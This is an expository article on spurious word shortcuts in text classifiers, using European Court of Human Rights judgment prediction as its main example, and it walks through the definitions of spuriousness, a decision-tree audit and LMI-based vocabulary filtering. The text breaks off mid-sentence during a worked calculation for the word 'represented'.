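# Spurious Lexical Shortcuts in Text Classifiers: Detecting Them with Shallow Decision Trees and Expert Review

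## Word shortcuts, benchmarks and the human rights cases used as the main example

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include a spam filter and a program that uses the facts of a court case to predict whether the court found a violation of someone's rights. The class that the program must predict is called the label. Developers give a learning algorithm many texts with known labels, and the algorithm adjusts the classifier until its predictions match those labels as often as possible. The classifier doesn't have to arrive at the label the way a person would. If a word happens to appear mostly in texts with one label, a rule based on that word reduces errors. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it works on the dataset but bypasses the reasoning that the task's designers wanted to test.

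T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, described an inexpensive audit for finding such words. They trained very small classifiers that could each use only a handful of words, then asked a lawyer which of the words those classifiers used could matter to a legal decision.

### Training, testing and benchmarks

The simplest way to represent text for an algorithm is to list every word in the vocabulary and record which of them each text contains. Each word is then a unigram, a single word used as a feature regardless of its position or neighbours. With a vocabulary of *d* words, a text becomes a row of *d* zeros and ones, so "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same row. Neural models such as BERT, a language model first trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to a task,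 do track word order. But Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that the first layer of such a model still resembles a bag of word features with position information added. Large models can therefore also use any shortcut that appears among unigrams.

To measure how well a classifier works, researchers train it on one part of their labelled texts, the training set, and score it on a test set that they held back. Often they keep a third part, the development set, for choosing settings. A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed split and an agreed score, so that different groups can compare their systems. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) combines seven English legal datasets into one benchmark. One criterion for choosing the datasets was that they should test, to some extent, whether systems can understand and reason about legal text. People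 read a benchmark score as evidence of such an ability, and a shortcut weakens that evidence without lowering the score.

Holding back a test set does protect against memorisation, since a classifier that merely stored its training texts would fail on new ones. It offers no such protection against shortcuts when both sets come from the same source, because whatever tied a word to a label in the training texts tied it to the same label in the test texts. Gardner and colleagues work this out with a simple model of biased data collection. Take a word that, in an unbiased collection, occurs equally often with label 1 and label 0. Someone assembling a dataset looks at each example and, whenever the word comes with label 0, discards the example with probability *r* and draws another. All the label-1 examples containing the word survive, but only a fraction 1 − *r* of the label-0 ones. Among texts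 with the word, the share carrying label 1 is then

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With no discarding, the share is one half. At *r* = 0.5 it is two thirds, and at *r* = 1 the word predicts the label perfectly. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the measured share converge on the biased value, in both the training set and the test set. Gardner and colleagues offer this procedure as a rough approximation of how human habits affect a dataset, not as a literal account of how anyone builds one. The approximation is accurate enough to show that a classifier can exploit the word at test time and will fail on data without the bias.

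### Early findings in inference, fact checking and argument

In 2018 two groups showed how well classifiers could do with such shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers had read photo captions and written one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote as a contradiction that she was *not* taking money for them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should have made the task impossible. This partial-input classifier got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor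 with more varied text, it got 52 to 54%, compared with about 35%. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were signs of contradiction, while "outdoors" and "animal" were signs of entailment. The ideas of being outdoors and of an animal both appear in the example that workers saw in the SNLI guidelines. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. In their SNLI count, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Three of the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction had to do with sleeping, presumably because the quickest way to contradict a caption about an activity is to say that the person is asleep. Single words did not explain all of their results. In one dataset the wrong hypotheses tended to be ungrammatical, and in another the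 classifier could use general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

Studies of fact checking and argument comprehension followed in 2019. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on only the claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence, and it scored 61.7% against a baseline of 33.3%. The same-source problem appears here because annotators had produced false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation. As a result, "did not" went with the label "refutes" in 83% of its occurrences in the training set and 90% in the development set. When the group wrote new pairs by hand so that each claim appeared once with supporting and once with refuting evidence, a leading system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, where chance is 50%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*,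 Niven and Kao (2019) examined a task in which a system must pick which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, had concluded that looking at words or phrases could not solve it. BERT's best run nevertheless scored 77%, three points below untrained people, and a BERT model that received only the two assumptions reached 71%. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each argument with the claim negated and the answer switched, so that every assumption was right once and wrong once, and the best score dropped to 53%. This mirrored test is stronger evidence than the earlier results, because the 77% and 71% are peaks over twenty runs (the medians are 71% and 68%) and the strongest single cue, the word "not", was barely useful in the original test set.

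These cues are still in the data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small neural model on SNLI hypotheses alone. It scored 61.6%, compared with 89.4% for the same model with premises. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also uses a hypothesis-only baseline.

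### The European Court of Human Rights and its case texts

In all of those datasets, people wrote the text to create a dataset, so it is unclear whether the problem is specific to crowd work. Court cases are a useful contrast because nobody wrote them to train a classifier, and experts can state with some precision what should count towards the outcome.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention and its protocols set out rights in numbered articles. Article 3 prohibits torture, Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, and Article 8 protects private and family life. An alleged article is one that the applicant says the state violated. The court may agree with the applicant on some points and disagree on others. In *Beleri v. Albania*, an example from the court's website, it found no violation of the right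 to liberty on one point but held that the continued pre-trial detention of a mayoral candidate breached the Convention.

Most applications to the European Court of Human Rights end without a judgment. The court declares a case inadmissible when it rejects it on formal or procedural grounds, for instance because the applicant missed the deadline or had not yet tried the available remedies at home. It does not examine whether the state violated a right, so the case is neither a violation nor a non-violation. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) criticize earlier datasets on this point in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. In 2025 the court decided 38,573 applications, 7,011 of them by judgment, and declared the other 31,562 inadmissible or struck them out (European Court of Human Rights, *Statistics 2025*). The proportions were similar from January to October 2026,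 when 23,207 of 26,894 applications ended without a judgment (European Court of Human Rights, *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026*).

When a complaint reaches judgment at the European Court of Human Rights, the court usually finds a violation. The Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* counts 914 judgments in 2025, 816 of which found at least one violation. Genuine non-violation cases are therefore scarce, which makes it hard to build a large dataset with equal numbers of violation and non-violation cases. Namazov and colleagues searched the court's public database, HUDOC, up to December 2025, using filters that a legal expert had helped to define, and found 15,221 violation cases and only 1,573 without a violation.

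Classifiers receive text from the FACTS section of the court's decision, which recounts what happened to the applicant. Court staff draft this section during the proceedings. It does not state the outcome, but T.Y.S.S and colleagues stress that the staff finalise it only once the outcome is known, so the wording may reflect the decision that a classifier is supposed to predict. Their legal expert explains that the court may highlight the national authorities' failures if it is going to find against the state, or their efforts to bring domestic law into line if it is going to find for the state. T.Y.S.S and colleagues also cite work by Masha Medvedeva and others that distinguishes between forecasting decisions from documents that existed beforehand and classifying decisions after the event. Forecasting was harder, as one would expect if the later texts carry traces of the result, but we cannot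 tell from this which words carry them.

### Two datasets and four tasks

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, released about 11,500 cases from the court's database, with 7,100 for training, 1,380 for development and 2,998 for testing. The training and development cases run from 1959 through 2013 and the test cases from 2014 through 2018. Splitting by date is more demanding than splitting at random, since the mix of complaints changes over the years, but the same institution wrote all the texts and a drafting habit can easily outlast the cut-off. The training set has equal numbers of violation and non-violation cases, and the negative half includes many inadmissible ones. In the test set, 66% of cases are violations, roughly the proportion in the database. Here too simple word features went a long way. A linear classifier using words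 and short phrases reached a macro-F1 of 71.8, and the best neural model 82.0. (Macro-F1 is the average over classes of F1, a score that combines precision and recall; random guessing scored 49.1.)

The second dataset is the human rights portion of LexGLUE, about 11,000 cases from 2001 to 2019, again split by date into 9,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. It contains only admissible cases. Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues kept ten of 66 articles, leaving out those that a state cannot violate, that hardly ever come up, or that depend on procedure and not on the facts. For each case, the dataset lists the articles that the court found violated and those that the applicant alleged were violated. The allegations come from *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021). Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *Explainable Statute Prediction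 via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025). The cases are unevenly spread across countries (Russia is the respondent in 229 of the 1,000 test cases and Turkey in 122), so a classifier could use a country's name as a cue.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues set up four tasks from the two datasets. The last column gives the macro-F1 of their neural baseline, built on a version of BERT for legal text, before they removed any distracting information.

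| Task | Input | Prediction | Dataset | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Facts | Whether the court found any violation | Chalkidis and colleagues, 2019 | 81.2 |
| B | Facts | Which articles the applicant alleged | LexGLUE | 68.4 |
| A | Facts | Which articles the court found violated | LexGLUE | 58.8 |
| A given B | Facts and alleged articles | Which articles the court found violated | LexGLUE | 68.2 |

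Task J has a single yes-or-no answer, so its score is not comparable with those of the other three tasks. Task B is close to topic classification. A text about a police search probably belongs with one article and a text about expropriation with another, and matching them doesn't require determining whether the complaint was justified.

Task A only partly tests legal judgment, because it overlaps with task B. Applicants alleged a violation of Article 6 in 60% of the LexGLUE training cases, and the court agreed in 85% of those. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising a fair-trial complaint and predicting a violation. For this reason, T.Y.S.S and colleagues added the fourth task, in which the classifier is given the allegations, as the judges are, and must decide which of them succeed. The ordinary score still overstates performance on this task, because the classifier gets credit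 for leaving out articles that nobody had alleged. When the group counted as negatives only the cases where an applicant had alleged the article and lost, macro-F1 fell from 68.2 to 59.0.

### The audit in outline

T.Y.S.S and colleagues looked for spurious words separately in each task, because a word that helps a classifier identify inadmissible cases in task J ("represented" is the main example) may not help in LexGLUE.

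1. Turn each text into unigrams, score every word by how strongly and how often it occurs with a label, and drop the words that fall below a threshold.
2. Train a shallow decision tree on the words that remain. The tree asks at most three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text contains a certain word, before it makes a prediction.
3. Record the words in the tree as candidate words, remove them from the vocabulary and train a new tree. Repeat for several rounds.
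4. Give the collected candidate words to a domain expert, who separates the spurious words from those that could play a part in the intended reasoning.
5. Test whether a full-sized classifier trained on the same texts relies on the spurious words.
6. If it does, repair the dataset or retrain the classifier, and measure again.

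## What makes a predictive word spurious

An expert can sort the candidate words only after "spurious" has been defined, and researchers use the term in several ways. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded the reasons given for objecting to certain correlations. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. The others were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (36%), that relying on it could do harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%), and some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if there is no causal link behind it.

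The word "represented" in the facts of a court case is associated with the label "non-violation", "amazing" in a film review with "positive", and "not" in a premise and hypothesis with "contradiction". A learning algorithm treats all three alike. Most people would say that "represented" has nothing to do with whether a state violated someone's rights and that "amazing" has a lot to do with whether a critic liked a film, but "not" is harder to classify.

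### The single-word rule

Gardner and colleagues give the strictest answer. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can turn up in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. If *x*ᵢ records whether word *i* is present and the label *y* is 0 or 1, then

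p(*y* = 1 | *x*ᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every word *i*.

With three labels, as in SNLI, the uniform share is one third. A classifier must then use combinations of words to predict the label. Gardner and colleagues argue that every task meant to test language understanding should have this property. Any word that departs from the uniform share is spurious, whatever it means, and that includes all three examples.

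They accept that "amazing" is useful when the only goal is to sort film reviews accurately, but they object to relying on it in tests of understanding. The link between "amazing" and praise reflects how often reviewers use the word, and a machine can exploit it without interpreting any sentence.

The formula 1/(2 − *r*) from their model of biased collection shows how far a dataset has moved from this ideal. The full derivation also has to account for the redraws. Suppose that a fraction *f* of unbiased texts contain the word, half of them with each label. A collector discards a text that has the word and label 0 with probability *r*, then starts again. Let *P* be the probability that the text the collector finally keeps has the word and label 1. Either the first draw is such a text, which happens with probability *f*/2, or the collector discards the first draw, which happens with probability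 *fr*/2, and faces the same odds as before:

*P* = *f*/2 + (*fr*/2)*P*, so *P* = *f* / (2 − *fr*).

The same reasoning gives the probability *Q* that the kept text has the word at all, with either label:

*Q* = *f*/2 + *f*(1 − *r*)/2 + (*fr*/2)*Q*, so *Q* = *f*(2 − *r*) / (2 − *fr*).

Dividing *P* by *Q* gives 1/(2 − *r*). The frequency *f* cancels out, so the same discarding habit distorts a rare word's label share as much as a common word's.

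We can also use the formula in reverse, to find *r* from a dataset. In the training set for task J, T.Y.S.S and colleagues found "represented" in 17% of the violation cases and 68% of the non-violation cases. The two classes are almost the same size, so about 80% of the cases with the word are non-violations. Setting 1/(2 − *r*) equal to 0.8 gives *r* = 0.75, as if someone had thrown away three out of every four violation cases that contained "represented". Nobody did this. The formula gives the size of the distortion but not its cause, which, as we'll see, is the layout of the court's documents.

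More data only makes the estimate of the biased share more precise. For a share of 80%, the standard error falls from 4 percentage points in 100 texts to 0.4 points in 10,000. Larger datasets also make weaker biases detectable. At *r* = 0.04 the share is 51%, which is indistinguishable from an even split in 100 texts but more than six standard errors away from it in 100,000. Gardner and colleagues therefore expect datasets to depart from the competency ideal in more and more detectable ways as they grow, and they use the same reasoning to derive a significance test for single words.

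### How far the rule reaches

The rule is most convincing when the label describes a relation between two texts. The presence of "nobody" in a premise or hypothesis should not indicate whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, however reliably the word signals a contradiction in SNLI. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) apply the rule only to inference and to duplicate-question detection (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing), where they call the assumption "relatively uncontroversial". This narrower scope is notable because Dodge and Smith both worked on the original paper.

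The rule is harder to defend when the input is a single text, such as a film review or a court case. A case that mentions beatings in custody is presumably more likely to end in a violation than one that doesn't, for reasons any judge would accept. Gardner and colleagues allow an exception in another task, deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb (as in "ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). After the verb "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost never belongs to the verb. They don't count this strong correlation as an artifact, since it is how English works.

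It is also unclear why the rule should stop at single words. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give four training texts: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset meets the competency condition exactly. A classifier can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Context can change the meaning of a pair just as it can change the meaning of a word, so by the same argument pairs should be uninformative too, then triples, and so on. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves the classifier nothing to learn. Gardner and colleagues concede that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. The problem also arises in real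 data. When Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI to even out the labels of single words, the average imbalance of a sample of word pairs roughly doubled.

Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader should assume so unless told otherwise. A dataset in which gifts brought joy and disappointment equally often would teach a model to ignore this tendency. This objection is weaker for test sets than for training sets, because one may reasonably want to test a model on questions that can't be answered from default assumptions, even if those assumptions are useful elsewhere.

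### Whether changing the word should change the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied to Gardner and colleagues using the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive labels. Under the single-word rule, the two correlations have the same status. But Eisenstein points out that we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, though hardly any who use "amazing" as criticism. He also notes that replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

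The second difference leads to a causal definition. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word, with everything else held fixed, would not change the correct label. A correlation is spurious if the word predicts the label even though the label is invariant to it. "Represented" is spurious because deleting the statement that a lawyer represented the applicant does not change how many rights the state violated. "Amazing" is not, at least in a short review, because replacing it often changes the verdict.

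Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that invariance and uniform label shares are separate properties. Its sentences consist of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, "pizza" is informative even though swapping the foods never changes the sentiment. Conversely, if writers negate exactly half of their sentences, whatever their opinion, "delicious" occurs equally often with both labels, even though adding or removing "not" always flips the label.

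Perfect balance of this kind is very unlikely in ordinary writing. If writers negate only one sentence in ten, positive adjectives appear in 90% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones. Eisenstein argues that no reasonable person would call this a bias in the data. A word must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation isn't enough. This supports the order of the audit, which uses statistics to find candidate words and then has a person who knows the subject select among them. Eisenstein goes further and says that no definition of spuriousness is meaningful without such knowledge.

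The causal definition needs some care with court cases. Eisenstein notes that researchers can often describe a task as either the text causing the label or the label causing the text. In the court data, the judges decide before the final wording of the facts is written, so editing a word in the published text cannot change their decision. Taken literally, the definition would therefore make every word spurious. It is more useful to ask what a competent judge would decide if the facts were as the edited text describes them. A lawyer can answer that question, but the dataset does not contain the answer.

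*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two ways of testing a model. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that should reverse the correct label and checks that the prediction reverses too. The auditor has to know which test to use for each word, and this is difficult for "not".

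### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Removing "not" from an inference pair often changes the correct label. In an example from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022), the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, the hypothesis is that it "will not grow", and the label is contradiction. If we blank out "not", we can no longer tell what the label should be. The word therefore matters to the reasoning, but a classifier that predicts contradiction whenever "not" appears is not reasoning about the pair.

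Joshi and colleagues describe such cases with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to texts that have the word and the label in question. It is the chance that the correct label would change if another word that fits the context took its place.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to texts that have neither the word nor the label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

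A feature's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) both depend on the context. For example, "not" contributes nothing when a premise describes a happy woman and the hypothesis says she angrily remarked that something will not work, because "angrily" already creates the contradiction. Joshi and colleagues therefore average both probabilities over texts, and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. A feature with low PS is irrelevant if its PN is also low, like a director's name in a review, or necessary but insufficient if its PN is high, like "not".

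To estimate PN, the group had a language model replace the feature in a random sample of 20 examples and labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in the data to go with the label "neutral". The sample is too small to give precise values, but the gap between 0 and 0.7 is wide enough to support the distinction. They add that knowledge of the subject is often enough to judge whether PN and PS are high or low, without an experiment.

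Joshi and colleagues' account of sufficiency is close to the single-word rule. Almost any word can lose its effect in some context, so almost every word has a PS below 1, and they admit that a strict reading would make all features spurious. They disagree with Gardner and colleagues about what a good model should do. Under the competency assumption, a prediction should not depend on any single word. Joshi and colleagues reply that it should depend on "not", and that the mistake is ignoring the words around it.

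Their experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. When they erased word overlap from a model's internal representation, its accuracy on pairs with high overlap but no entailment fell sharply. Erasing the planted exclamation marks had little effect. Necessary words are also harder to test. An auditor can swap a director's name and expect the same prediction, but has to keep "not" and change the words around it, which may add new difficulties. The same RoBERTa model, a successor to BERT, got 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs right in one set with high word overlap and 93.6% in another. The harder set contained constructions that were rare in the training data, so the low score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

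### Three sources of distracting signal in the court cases

T.Y.S.S and colleagues needed a definition that a lawyer could apply to a list. They call an attribute distracting if it correlates strongly with the label but an expert would not use it to make a prediction. They apply the term to words and to whole-text attributes such as length, and group three mechanisms under it.

A word can be spurious because of confounding, in which a third factor influences both the text and the label. In task J that factor is admissibility. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation", 2,608 are inadmissible, and almost all of these open with a formulaic sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases this information appears in a separate PROCEDURE section, which the dataset leaves out, so "represented" predicts non-violation. Paragraph numbers also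 correlate with admissibility, because the facts of an admissible case begin further into the document. The first paragraph number averages 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in non-violation cases. Text length is confounded too, because the court needs fewer facts to dismiss a case on formal grounds. Non-violation cases average 35 sentences and violation cases average 55.

Another mechanism is reverse causation, in which the outcome shapes the text. For example, court staff may add emphasis to the facts once they know the decision. The boundary between reverse causation and confounding is not sharp. T.Y.S.S and colleagues remark that the "represented" pattern could also be called reverse causation if the division into sections depends on the outcome. They use "confounder" loosely enough to include both.

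The remaining group is other attributes that happen to correlate with the label, and the main example is the respondent state. Applicants bring certain complaints more often against a small number of governments, so a country's name helps to predict which articles are at issue. As T.Y.S.S and colleagues put it, no judge would decide a case a certain way because it was against a particular government. But the name may stand in for facts that do matter. Their expert mentions prison overcrowding as a pattern specific to particular states, and a classifier that associates such a state with Article 3 has learned something true. The name is still spurious under the causal test, because changing the country while keeping the description of the cells would not change the right decision.

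More than one of the objections in Bell and Wang's survey can also apply at once, as they do to the respondent state. Its correlation with the outcome might well hold in next year's cases, so poor generalisation is a weak reason to reject it. T.Y.S.S and colleagues reject nationality because it is a forbidden ground for a decision, which is a judgment about what courts ought to do. They reject "represented" because it has no legal bearing.

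Grouping the mechanisms is practical because the expert can reject a word without first working out how it came to predict the label. The mechanism does matter when repairing the data. Leaving out inadmissible cases, as LexGLUE does, removes the formulaic sentence, but no selection of judgments would remove an emphasis that staff added after the decision.

### What the choice means for an audit

The table applies the three definitions to the examples so far.

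| Feature | Single-word rule | Causal test | Working definition of T.Y.S.S and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "represented" in a court case | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| "amazing" in a film review | Spurious | Usually not spurious | Not spurious |
| "not" in an inference pair | Spurious | Usually not spurious | Unclear |
| Respondent state | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Text length | Spurious, if it counts as a simple feature | Spurious | Spurious |

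"Not" has no clear place in the last column because the answer depends on how the auditor phrases the question. An expert asked to solve an inference problem would certainly use the word, but one who sees it alone on a list, as the lawyer saw the court vocabulary, might well say that it means nothing by itself.

Under the single-word rule, the audit requires only a count of words and labels, with no expert, so two auditors with the same data will get the same list. But the list is long and mixes very different things. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found that the words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to "neutral" were "for" and "to". In the court cases, the rule would mark as spurious both words from a description of ill-treatment and words from the formulaic sentence about the applicant's lawyer.

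Under the causal test or the working definition, a subject expert has to judge each word and needs to know exactly what the task is for. "Represented" is spurious in a test of legal reasoning about violations, but it would be a good cue for a clerk picking out inadmissible decisions. Bell and Wang conclude from their survey that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user intends and is rarely a property of the data alone.

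An auditor looking for defects in a benchmark has to distinguish a word from the rule that uses it. "Represented" is a spurious word because it has no bearing on whether a state violated the Convention, so any rule that relies on it is a shortcut. "Not" is relevant to whether two sentences contradict each other, so an expert should not mark it as irrelevant. But the rule that "not" means contradiction is still a shortcut, and an auditor who asks only which words are irrelevant will miss it.

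## Filtering the vocabulary before training a tree

The audit begins by reducing the vocabulary. A few thousand court cases contain many different words, most of them rare, and rare words often match a label by chance. If a word occurs in only three texts and the dataset has two equally common labels, the probability that all three texts have the same label is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. Among 10,000 such words, about 2,500 would occur with only one label in the training set, even if none of them were related to it.

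Near the top of a tree these words do little harm, since a split that separates three of the 7,100 training cases in task J from the rest hardly reduces the number of errors. The tree is more likely to choose them lower down, where it has already split the cases into small groups, and in later rounds, after the auditor has removed the strongly predictive words. The risk is greatest in task A given B, where T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained a separate tree for each article. Applicants alleged a violation of Article 9, on freedom of religion, in only 81 of the 9,000 LexGLUE training cases, and the court found one in 40 of them. Of the words that occur in exactly five of those 81 cases, about one in 18 will by chance appear only in cases where the court found a violation or only in cases where it did not.

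T.Y.S.S and colleagues added a filter to keep trees from picking very sparse words. In the main text, they describe filtering the terms extracted from the trees, but in the appendix they describe the filtered vocabulary as the trees' input. Only filtering before training, as in the appendix, would stop a tree from choosing a sparse word.

### Turning text into words

Before counting words, the auditor has to decide what counts as a word. T.Y.S.S and colleagues split the text at whitespace, which is easy to reproduce but treats "lawyer" and "lawyer," as different words unless the punctuation is removed first. Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation before splitting. Capital letters can also distinguish one word from another. The court study prints its words in lower case, so "march" in its list for task A given B could mean the month or a demonstration. The latter would be relevant to Article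 11, on freedom of assembly.

Small differences in matching can change what a feature measures. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose short text patterns, written as code, and then tested how each pattern was related to the label. One of their patterns for film reviews looks for "disappoint" as a whole word, so it misses "disappointing". Another looks for the letters of "brilliant" anywhere, so it also matches "brilliantly". A pattern meant to find "favorite" in a review with a negation checks for the letters "no" anywhere in the text, which also matches "know" and "another". That pattern was associated with positive reviews, which is less surprising given that almost any long review would pass the negation check.

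Stemming cuts the endings off words, and lemmatisation replaces each word with its dictionary form. Either can help in languages with many word forms. English has one form of "represented", but Polish has "reprezentowany" for a man, "reprezentowana" for a woman, and further forms for groups, so a tree split on one form finds only some of the relevant cases. T.Y.S.S and colleagues expect their method to need stems or lemmas in such languages. The same problem can occur in English if the features are bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. In SNLI, Román Jaimes found "is sleeping", "are sleeping", "sleeping in" and "is asleep" as separate signs of contradiction. But stemming can also merge words that an expert would want to judge separately. For example, a common English stemmer reduces "applicant" and "application" to the same stem.

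The auditor can also record either whether a text contains a word or how often. Recording presence suits a tree that asks yes-or-no questions, but it lets text length affect which words are kept. For example, a word might have a 1% chance of appearing in any sentence, whatever the outcome. If every case in task J had the average length for its label (55 sentences for violations, 35 for non-violations), the word would appear in 42% of violation cases and 30% of non-violation cases. Counts relative to the total amount of text would show no difference. But counts give extra weight to repetition, so a name that occurs fifty times in one judgment is treated as fifty pieces of evidence.

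### Pointwise and local mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a word is among texts with a given label and how common it is overall. For a word *t* and a label *y*,

PMI(*t*, *y*) = log [ p(*t* | *y*) / p(*t*) ].

If the word is as common in texts with the label as in all texts, the ratio is 1 and PMI is 0. PMI is positive if the word is more common with the label and negative if it is less common. Schuster and colleagues write the ratio as p(*y* | *t*) / p(*y*), which is equal by Bayes' rule.

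PMI does not account for how often a word occurs. With two equally common labels, its maximum is log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. Every word that occurs with only one label reaches this maximum, so a word from three cases ties with a word from three thousand. Linguists had the same problem when they used PMI to find words that belong together. In the blog post *collocations in wikipedia, part 2*, Kelcey (2011) ranked pairs of adjacent words in Wikipedia by PMI, and 250,000 pairs that each occurred once tied for first place. Evert, in *Surprisingly large MI scores*, also reports very high scores for word sequences seen only once or twice. According to Gardner and colleagues, earlier studies of dataset artifacts dealt with this by adding arbitrary frequency cut-offs.

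Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the joint frequency of the word and the label:

LMI(*t*, *y*) = p(*t*, *y*) × PMI(*t*, *y*).

With LMI, a rare word gets a low score however one-sided it is. (*Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* makes a related correction, adding the logarithm of the joint frequency to PMI instead of multiplying.) But LMI can favour common words too much. When Schuster and colleagues ranked bigrams by LMI for the "refutes" label in FEVER, "to be" came eighth, although only half of its occurrences had that label. It ranked above "unable to", which had the label 88% of the time. *FaVIQ* (2021) lists "is a", "of the" and "in the" among FEVER's top bigrams for claims that the evidence supports. *AmbiFC* (2021), a fact-checking dataset based on questions that people really asked, still uses a frequency cut-off, calculating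 LMI only for bigrams with more than 50 occurrences.

### Which total to divide by

The estimate of p(*t*, *y*) is the number of times the word and the label occur together, divided by a total, |*D*|. T.Y.S.S and colleagues define |*D*| as the number of unique words in the training set and cite Schuster and colleagues for the measure. But Schuster and colleagues define |*D*| as the number of occurrences of all n-grams (sequences of one or more words), including repeats.

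If an auditor counts occurrences, the divisor should be the total number of occurrences. If the auditor records presence, as in the example below, it should be the number of texts. Dividing by the number of unique words would not give probabilities, because the results, added up over all words and labels, would equal the average number of occurrences per word instead of 1. For example, "the" might occur hundreds of thousands of times in a collection with a vocabulary of 50,000, which would give it a "probability" well above 1.

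The definition may just be a mistake in the write-up, and it may have had no effect. If |*D*| appears only in p(*t*, *y*), a wrong value multiplies every LMI score by the same constant, which doesn't change the ranking. Román Jaimes reports LMI scores in the thousands, so he evidently used raw counts with no divisor. The error would matter if the same |*D*| were also used to estimate p(*t*), because it would add a constant to every PMI. With 7,100 cases and a vocabulary of 50,000, that constant is log(50,000 / 7,100), or about 1.95. "Represented" would then have a positive PMI with both labels, which is impossible because no word can be more common than average in both halves of a dataset.

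LMI scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of about 0.0015 for "did not" and the "refutes" label in FEVER's training data. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which introduced a fact-checking dataset made through a game, reports about 0.0086 for the same pair.

### The filter applied to "represented"

T.Y.S.S and colleagues calculate a word's LMI for the positive and the negative label and take the difference. In task J, and for each article in task A given B, they use the absolute difference, because both labels describe something of interest (the court found a violation or it did not). In tasks A and B, they compare one article with everything else and keep the sign, so only words associated with that article score highly. The negative label in task B means only that the complaint was about something else.

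The signed version is less suitable for task A. In about 18% of the training cases that count as negative for Article 6, the applicant had alleged a violation of that article and lost. A word typical of unsuccessful fair-trial complaints would get a negative score, and the filter would drop it.

The training set for task J has 3,551 violation cases and 3,549 non-violation cases. A table in the court study gives the "percentage" of cases containing "represented" as 0.17 and 0.68. These must be fractions. Read literally as percentages, they would mean 6 violation cases and 24 non-violation cases, far too few for a word that belongs to the standard opening of 2,608 inadmissible cases. As fractions they give about 604 and 2,413 cases, or 3,017 in all, which is 42.5% of the training set. With natural logarithms,

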